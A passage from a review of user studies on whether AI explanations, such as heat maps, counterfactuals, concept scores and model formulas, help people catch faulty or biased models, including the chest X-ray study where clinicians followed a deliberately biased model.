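The questions also named each attribute, so participants did not have to think of colour themselves. Even so, the colour bias was easy to miss. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier test of the generator with 30 people and example images, 43 per cent found a colour bias and 47 per cent found a rotation bias. Neither study asked participants whether the model was fit for use. Sixt and colleagues had tried that question in pilot studies, but people approved models they knew were biased.

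### What a heat map cannot express

A heat map works well when a cue occupies its own region of the image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), one map for the answer "train" highlights the rails below the train, and a viewer can guess that the network has learned to look for rails. But an animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal does not show which of them the network used. Colin and colleagues offered a similar reason why heat maps failed on foxes.

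Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs, after studying similar photographs with the network's answers. Those who also saw heat maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the rest. The heat maps led people to mention the sort of features they highlight. It is unclear whether the maps also distracted people from properties such as colour.

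Reliance on the absence of a feature is even harder to see in a heat map. A knee model may label an image "healthy" because it has no tag, but a heat map can at most highlight the empty corner. In a grid, the viewer could see that none of the knees confidently labelled "healthy" has a tag, and a counterfactual could add a tag and show that the label changes.

| Form | What it can express about the knee model | What it leaves open |
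|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The corner of the image affected this answer. | Whether the tag's presence, brightness or lettering mattered |
| Grid of examples | Tagged images tend to get the answer "arthritis". | Whether the model uses the tag or something that accompanies it |
| Counterfactual | Adding a tag changes this answer to "arthritis". | How often this happens, and which change mattered if several things changed |
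| Score for a named concept | "Tag" pushes answers towards "arthritis". | Any cue that nobody has named |

### A heat map that contains the answer

When a heat map doesn't help, the map may be poor or people may have trouble reading it. To separate these possibilities, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included an "oracle", an artificial map that always contained the answer to one of the study's tasks.

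Two networks were trained to detect buses and trains. One learned from mislabeled images of cars, vans and trucks, so it actually detected cars. Participants, who had some experience of machine learning, studied 32 examples and then judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. When a network had answered "bus or train", the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if the image contained no vehicle. When a network had answered "no", the oracle highlighted some other object. Anyone who worked out this rule could infer both networks' answers and check them against the image.

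People without explanations chose correctly 67.8 per cent of the time. Those who had the oracle map throughout scored 75.6 per cent, which is not a significant improvement and well short of the 100 per cent that the map made possible. The study had only 43 participants in seven groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People who saw SmoothGrad maps only while studying had the highest score, 80.0 per cent, and those who also had them during the test had the lowest, 48.9 per cent.

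The written answers are more informative. Five of the 12 people who saw the oracle mentioned that one network misclassified cars as buses or trains, compared with one of the six who saw no maps and three of the 24 who saw real heat maps. But people interpreted the oracle in very different ways, and one decided that a network was detecting "long horizontal smears".

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Five of the six people who saw no heat maps noticed the simple pattern that "no" answers stayed the same. Only three of the 24 who saw real heat maps described it. Some of the others developed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

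The oracle shows that displaying the right information is not enough, but it does not show how people would read an ideal heat map. Im and colleagues drew the oracle by rules instead of measuring what the networks used, and participants had to discover those rules themselves. A caption explaining the rules might have helped more than a better map.

### Similar cases and people's own intuition

An overseer deciding a single case can also look at similar ones. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 laypeople whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label.

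On photographs of everyday things, people shown similar images were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for those shown only the confidence score and 72.6 per cent for those shown Grad-CAM heat maps. People shown a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, did about as well as those with Grad-CAM (72.1 per cent). Heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. But when the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

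This advantage depended on people being able to see the difference. On dog photographs, some of them altered to fool the classifier, accuracy was 57.2 per cent with similar images and 61.7 per cent with the confidence score alone. The similar images often showed a breed that laypeople could not tell from the true one.

Similar images give rebutting evidence, because they can suggest that a label is wrong but don't show what the model relied on. If the knee model correctly reports arthritis because of a tag, images of three other arthritic knees will only confirm the answer.

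In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a biography. Each person first decided alone, then saw the AI's predictions for the same cases. Half of the predictions came with feature weights from LIME, and half came with two similar cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5 per cent of the cases.

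| Help | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Some people overrode the AI because they had a firm view of the answer, such as a participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, or saw a sign that its prediction was unreliable. Seeing feature weights made it harder for people to form their own view. One participant described scanning the coloured words of a biography instead of reading it, and people with a weak intuition often deferred to the AI. Seeing similar cases let people form a view first, and they were quick to doubt the AI if it had been wrong about both cases.

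Much of this benefit may come from the true answers, which the feature weights did not include. Copying those answers would have given only 63 per cent accuracy on income and 60 per cent on professions, so people must have combined them with their own judgement. But showing that the form of explanation itself helped would require a comparison without the true answers.

Feature weights did lead some participants, mainly those with machine learning experience, to discount a prediction when they saw that gender, a possible spurious or proxy feature, had a high weight. To do this, they had to know already that models can be biased.

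### Inferences that explanations do not support

People also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 laypeople four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it did not as "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

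One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. It did not show whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, but people often assumed it did. Another was a counterfactual stating that a patient with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30 would have been at low risk. Many people took this to mean that those two measurements were the most influential.

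| Explanation | People who understood what it stated |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two measurements affect the answer | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

Counterfactuals helped the most people recognise that they could not infer the other statement, but only 39 per cent did so, barely more than the third expected from guessing. The two charts were the easiest to understand but among the most likely to mislead. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who correctly declined to draw one.

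An overseer could make a similar mistake with a perfectly faithful counterfactual. If it shows that a wider gap between the bones would have changed the answer to "healthy", she may conclude that the model mainly uses the gap, even though removing the tag might also have changed the answer. A note under the explanation saying that other changes could have the same effect would at least warn her, but Xuan and colleagues did not test such a note.

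### Concepts that a person can correct

A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. It detects a short list of named concepts in the input, then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. A person who thinks the model got a concept wrong can correct that concept and see the updated answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, participants judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

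| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts alongside the model's answer did not significantly improve their overall accuracy in either experiment. It did help with the emails the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. There was no such significant difference in the sparrow experiment.

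About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86 per cent, a just statistically significant improvement over the answer alone. The people who used the feature may have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference for the emails.

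People were better at spotting wrongly detected concepts when the concepts were plainly visible. With the sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, a d′ of about 1.2. With the emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong ones and 9 per cent of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.6.

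A bottleneck does not rule out spurious features, because the part that detects the concepts is itself a neural network. The sparrow dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped chest". A network trained on such labels may learn to detect a striped chest from some other cue. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem in their test images by choosing birds whose relevant features were all visible and checking the labels by hand.

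In a knee model of this kind, the detector for "narrow gap" could respond to the hospital's tag on the image. A doctor could see that the gap was normal, correct the concept and get the right answer without suspecting the tag. If the knee in a tagged image really did have a narrow gap, she would find nothing to correct.

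## Apartment prices and whether people look at the explanation

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a linear model with two inputs can be shown in full as a one-line formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2018) tested whether showing people such a formula helps them use the model. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Seeing the formula helped them predict the model's answers but made them worse at correcting some of its largest mistakes.

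### One model, shown in four ways

Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its distance from the subway and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented to them. Participants practised on ten apartments whose sale prices they then learned. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

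The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even the people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model. People with a model did better on average than those without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

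### The price of a second bathroom

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The table compares them with an ordinary apartment from the practice round.

| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Two-feature prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 750 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| Unusual, real | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Unusual, invented | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none |

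The two real apartments have the same floor area and one bedroom each. The formula adds $350,000 for a second bathroom, but the apartment with two bathrooms sold for $200,000 less than the other, so the formula's prediction for it was $541,000 too high. Extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, so the number of bathrooms is probably partly a proxy for a better layout. In a one-bedroom apartment, a second bathroom mostly takes space from the other rooms. The eight-feature model includes bedrooms, but its prediction was still about $451,000 too high. It adds a separate effect for each feature and cannot represent that a bathroom is worth less when there are few bedrooms.

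People who saw the formula could see both the $350,000 and the single bedroom. Yet in both experiments, their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were closer to the model's excessive price than the estimates of people who saw no formula. The result for the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, but people who saw the formula made larger errors in estimating the sale price. People who had no model came closer to that price than people who had one.

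### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula had guessed well, so the number they saw was far too high.

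In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard of the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This design also let the researchers measure how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not change significantly when the researchers labelled the hidden model a "human expert".

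The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. The formula still did harm, which favours overload as the explanation. Half of the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The warning moved their estimates further from the model's excessive prices, and the formula made no significant difference for this group.

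However, nobody measured where participants looked. The message also told them that the combination mattered, so it helped them judge the problem as well as notice it. It appeared only where the model's price was far too high, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have abandoned a good prediction just as readily.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag unusual inputs. This would help with a one-bedroom apartment that has three bathrooms, but probably not with the knee model. Half of the first hospital's images carry the tag, so a tagged image is not unusual there.

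Only the researchers themselves found the formula useful. They saw its large weight on bathrooms and used it to choose apartments on which the model would fail. Someone making an approval decision has time for that kind of search, but someone pricing one apartment after another probably does not.

### How long people spend on an explanation

An explanation can also fail because people barely look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and were surprised by how little time participants spent on any of them. The analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while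 others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that this was a harsh test, because it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some people may also have read the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

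The time people took is better evidence. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Looking less closely when the AI agrees is reasonable for catching wrong outputs, but it makes wrong reasons easy to miss. When the knee model correctly reports arthritis because of the tag, a doctor who has reached the same diagnosis has little reason to study the heat map, which may be the only sign of the fault.

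Spending longer on an explanation did not reliably improve people's judgement either. People took about four times as long with a text as with no explanation, partly because they had to read it. Texts multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5, mainly among people with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with them, these inexperienced readers switched in 77 per cent of cases where it was right and 73 per cent where it was wrong, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1. For all participants and formats together, the figures were 48 and 34 per cent, a d′ of about 0.4. The inexperienced subgroup is small, but its results suggest that the texts mostly raised people's threshold for objecting.

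### Habit, or a weighing of effort

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute such behaviour to habit and bias. Evaluating every explanation is tiring, so people form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow it by default. To interrupt this habit, Buçinca and colleagues propose cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think at the moment of decision.

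In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the AI's output immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click a button to see it, give their own answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

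| Condition | Right ingredient | Followed the AI | Another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing helped people reject wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. Over all meals, forcing made no significant difference. People chose correctly 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly on about 67 per cent of meals with forcing and 72 per cent without. On a rough calculation, d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion fell from 0.5 to 0.2, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, and also readier to object. People tended to do best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted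 least, so an employer who picks the most popular interface may get one that leads to more errors when the AI is wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it chose, and the path crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

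- In small and medium mazes, the path did not reduce the share of wrong suggestions that people followed. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it did.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked less well than the highlighted path.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.
- People followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.
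- People gave up more pay to have an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

These results are hard to explain as a fixed habit. Every participant in the bonus experiment worked at both rates of pay, and they followed the AI less when more money was at stake. A defender of the habit account could reply that a bonus would interrupt a habit too, and that spotting a blue line takes no careful thought, but a habit that money interrupts so easily is not very different from weighing effort against reward.

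The effort account also has difficulty explaining the meal results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. This fits the 30-second wait, but people who answered first could then accept the suggestion with almost no effort. Perhaps checking had become easier for them, since they already had an answer to compare. The three designs also showed no significant differences, although one took a click and another half a minute. With so few people in each condition, the lack of a difference is only weak evidence against the account.

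Differences between people are a more serious problem for it. Both teams measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Checking should feel like less of a burden to people who enjoy such thinking. But when Buçinca and colleagues showed the explanation immediately, people with a high need for cognition found the right ingredient on only 8 per cent of the meals where the AI was wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the others. They also followed the wrong suggestion more often (77 per cent of the time, compared with 50), partly because the others made more mistakes of their own. Enjoying thinking was evidently not enough to make people check, as we would expect from the habit account. In the large mazes, need for cognition did not significantly change how much the explanation helped.

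A combination of the two accounts fits the data best. People follow the AI by default, and effort and stakes affect how easily something stops them from doing so. This doesn't fully explain the apartment experiments, because people could have saved effort by ignoring the formula, yet showing it on the screen made them do worse.

A spurious feature is a hard case on either account. A path through a wall in the maze proves that the answer is wrong, but a heat map centred on a tag only gives a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the effort of interpreting the map doesn't help that patient. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary highlights are less informative than their paths. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of single predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead.

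### Practice at finding faults

If people do not examine explanations by default, training might teach them to. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with ten words highlighted by LIME, and answered again. They did this for two rounds of ten reviews. Between the rounds, about three-quarters of the participants practised debugging on eight other reviews, where they corrected the highlights, said whether the AI was right and received feedback. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the reviews in the main rounds but only half of the practice reviews, because the researchers wanted to encourage a critical attitude.

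| When the AI disagreed with the person's first answer | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 64% | 61% |
| Right AI answers rejected | 62% | 70% |

Practice made people rely on the AI less, but they were no better at choosing when to rely on it. Their accuracy fell significantly, from 67 to 63 per cent, although the changes in the table were not significant overall. Tiredness may explain some of the drop, since the sessions averaged 51 minutes. In the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets raised both hits and false alarms. Here, frequent faults seem to have raised only false alarms. People probably learned from the practice that the AI and its highlights can both fail, but had no reliable way to tell when.

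### Does the order of the errors matter?

He and colleagues also varied the order of the practice reviews. After practice, the group that saw the AI's worst cases first relied on it markedly less, switching to its answer in 29 per cent of disagreements, down from 39 per cent. However, the differences between the orders were not significant.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, tested for order effects in 713 people who corrected a model's explanations. Nourani and colleagues had found in 2021 that people who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much, but Honeycutt and colleagues had found no effect of order in 2020. In the new experiments, participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box marking the region that had supposedly led a model to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the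 face.

In the first experiment, 60 per cent of the model's boxes were right overall. Halfway through, this share rose from 40 to 80 per cent for one group and fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another, while for a third it stayed constant. The order of the errors made a small difference on difficult photographs with wrong boxes. When people had seen most of the errors early, their own boxes overlapped the model's by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. In the second experiment, participants believed the model had been updated between two sessions, and its earlier performance did not affect how much they agreed with it afterwards. Trust ratings did not depend on the order in either experiment.

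The quality of the corrections is more informative than the small effect of order. Participants' boxes covered about three-quarters of the face on average, even though the photographs were blurred and time was short. Unlike the people predicting which students would graduate, they could not skip the explanation, because judging it was their whole task. A hospital might therefore learn more by asking someone to check the highlighted regions on a set of X-rays than by placing a heat map beside every diagnosis. But the checker would need to know which parts of an X-ray can bear on the disease, which takes more expertise than finding a face.

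## Clinicians given a biased chest X-ray model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a model uses the wrong parts of a chest X-ray. In this randomised study of 457 clinicians, a biased model made their diagnoses much worse, and heat maps that showed the model's fault made little difference. Doctors who treat lung disease should be well placed to notice such a fault, because they know which parts of an X-ray can bear on a diagnosis. Regulators have hoped that they would, and the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

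### The patients and the models

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, each read up to nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

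The clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. A standard model produced all the scores in three of the six cases, and a biased model produced the score for one disease in the other three. The researchers did not tell the clinicians which kind of case they were seeing. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see only the scores.

There were three biased models, and each clinician saw only one of them. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the study's registration, gives their rules.

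| Disease | The biased model always gave a high score if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50. The researchers trained one model to predict age from the X-ray and presented it as a pneumonia model. An image in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows this model's heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlights the bones, whose low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

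The three cues are not equally spurious. A filter has nothing to do with lung disease, but older people get pneumonia more often, so a doctor may reasonably consider it a little more readily in a patient of 85. The model was wrong to treat age as sufficient evidence of pneumonia. Its score also gave the clinicians no new information, because they could already see the patient's age and every patient over 80 got a high score. The knee model's score is equally uninformative at the hospital that tags every image.

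### Changes in accuracy

Accuracy is the share of individual judgements that were correct. The table combines the changes Jabbour and colleagues reported with the accuracy levels in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| Help | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
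| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The registered definition of accuracy covers all three diseases, but the bias affected only one. If the published figures follow that definition, accuracy on the affected disease probably fell by more than the table shows.

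With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, but the interval includes a benefit of 7 points, which would have undone more than half of the harm.

But clinicians also did about 1.5 points better with heat maps when they used the standard model. If the heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model. Without heat maps, clinicians did 14.2 points worse with the biased model than with the standard one, and with heat maps, 13.5 points worse. The best estimate is therefore that the heat maps made almost no difference to how well clinicians told the two models apart, though this estimate is imprecise too.

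### Why specificity fell

The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Heat maps did little to restore specificity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians assess 100 patients aged over 80, of whom 40 have pneumonia. Without the model, they recognise it in 30 of the 40 and rule it out in 43 of the other 60, so they are right 73 times. The biased model predicts pneumonia for all 100. If its predictions lead the clinicians to diagnose pneumonia in 3 more of the patients who have it and 14 more of those who do not, they are right 62 times. Accuracy falls from 73 to 62 per cent, but specificity falls further, from 72 to 48 per cent. Accuracy shows only part of the damage because the model's prediction is right for the patients who do have pneumonia.

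The fall in specificity is also evidence that clinicians followed the model. They mostly made the same mistake as the model when they could have overridden it. If the extra information had merely confused them, they would probably have missed more disease as well.

### Where detection failed

The first of the four steps largely succeeded by design, because the biased score was always high and so always came with a heat map. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers considered the maps obvious because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. However, the pneumonia map only showed bones, so a clinician had to work out that a model could infer age from a collarbone. The COPD model is an even harder case. If the filter changed the whole image, there was no specific region for a map to highlight.

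Clinicians may not have noticed the highlighted bones. People often spend only seconds on an explanation, and the registered outcomes cover diagnoses and treatments, so we can't tell from them whether anyone studied the maps.

Other clinicians may have noticed the bones but not judged them irrelevant. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7 per cent of participants did not know that AI models could have systematic demographic biases. Someone who has never heard of such a bias has little reason to connect a bright collarbone with the patient's age. According to the news site Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested this lack of knowledge as one reason for the result. They also suggested that clinicians needed more training with the explanations and that text might work better than images. Knowing about such biases might not have helped, though. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants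 who knew about possible spurious signals and saw heat maps still did not firmly reject the faulty model.

Finally, a clinician may have dismissed the map as irrelevant and still followed the score. She could have ignored the score without asking permission or writing a report. But clinicians working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of judgements, so a score of 90 could still sway someone who was unsure.

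The study varied both the biased scores and the maps, so it can separate their effects. But failures to notice, judge and act all end in the same wrong diagnosis, so the study cannot tell them apart. A right diagnosis is also ambiguous, because a clinician who rejects "pneumonia" when the laboratory results do not fit has found rebutting evidence and may never have looked at the map. The study could have distinguished these cases by asking clinicians which area the map highlighted, whether that area could bear on the disease, and whether they would keep using the model.

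### Limits of the study

The last of those questions would have measured an approval decision, which the study did not include. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three sets of standard ones, and so had almost no chance to discover that the model gave every patient over 80 a high score.

In other ways, the survey may have made detection easier than it is at work. Half of the cases with AI contained a biased prediction, and people generally miss fewer targets when targets are common. Participants also had no patients waiting. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to compound errors from automation bias. But doctors may take more care over a real patient than over a case in a web survey.

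The participants had a median age of 34 and were not radiologists. Someone who regularly reads chest X-rays might find a map of the spine more suspicious, but expertise helps only with what the explanation shows. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not evaluate how the system had classified the cancer as a whole.

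The researchers submitted the study's registration in October 2023, more than eight months after the last participant had finished, so it does not prove that they chose their outcomes in advance.

### Explanations that do not match the prediction

In the 2023 study, the biased model produced both the wrong scores and the strange heat maps. Two other experiments kept the predictions good and changed only the explanations. They show whether people react to a bad explanation alone, but a person who reacts by rejecting the prediction usually makes a worse decision, because the predictions are good.

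Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw the prediction of a fairly accurate model, and some of these also saw a heat map, which came from one of three sources:

- the model that made the prediction, whose maps focused on the eyes and the lines of the face
- a second model, trained on photographs in which the background became brighter with the person's age, whose maps often covered both face and background
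- a program that placed random spots near the edge of the image, away from the face.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and matching map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the model that used the background | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

The model's predictions helped, but none of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the model. The experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year between groups, so a large effect on accuracy is unlikely. The estimates of trust were less precise, and random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's.

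People also found the bad maps surprisingly reasonable. When asked how reasonable and easy to understand the maps were, they gave the matching maps 5.4 out of 7, the maps from the second model 5.1, and the random maps 4.7. Some participants noticed that the maps were wrong. One wrote that the highlighted areas were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model did a poor job of recognising faces but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

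The second participant recognized the fault but did not act on it, which was sensible here because the predictions were good and the strange maps were unfaithful. A clinician who reasoned the same way about the biased pneumonia model would be making a mistake, but she could not tell which situation she was in from what was on her screen. She would have to check the predictions against known diagnoses.

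The second experiment tested doctors, and its explanations were lists of reasons instead of heat maps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten facts that most influenced each dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

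For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without the clinicians' knowledge, so that facts appeared with the wrong effects. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four junior doctors. Unlike the people guessing ages, these clinicians evidently took in enough of the explanations to be affected by them.

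It is less clear that the shuffled explanations led to worse doses. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the score could have fallen partly because clinicians became less confident, which is a reasonable response to an explanation that makes no sense. The result is suggestive at best, because the study had eight clinicians and ten cases, and everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

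### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians do not catch a model's mistakes, a program could try to hide the doubtful predictions from them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the Michigan team, tested this. This time the team published its plan before collecting data, and the errors were a working model's own. The team gave 259 clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure each, the first three without AI. In the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

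The table covers only the diseases for which the predictions were wrong or withheld, and shows whether clinicians chose the right treatment.

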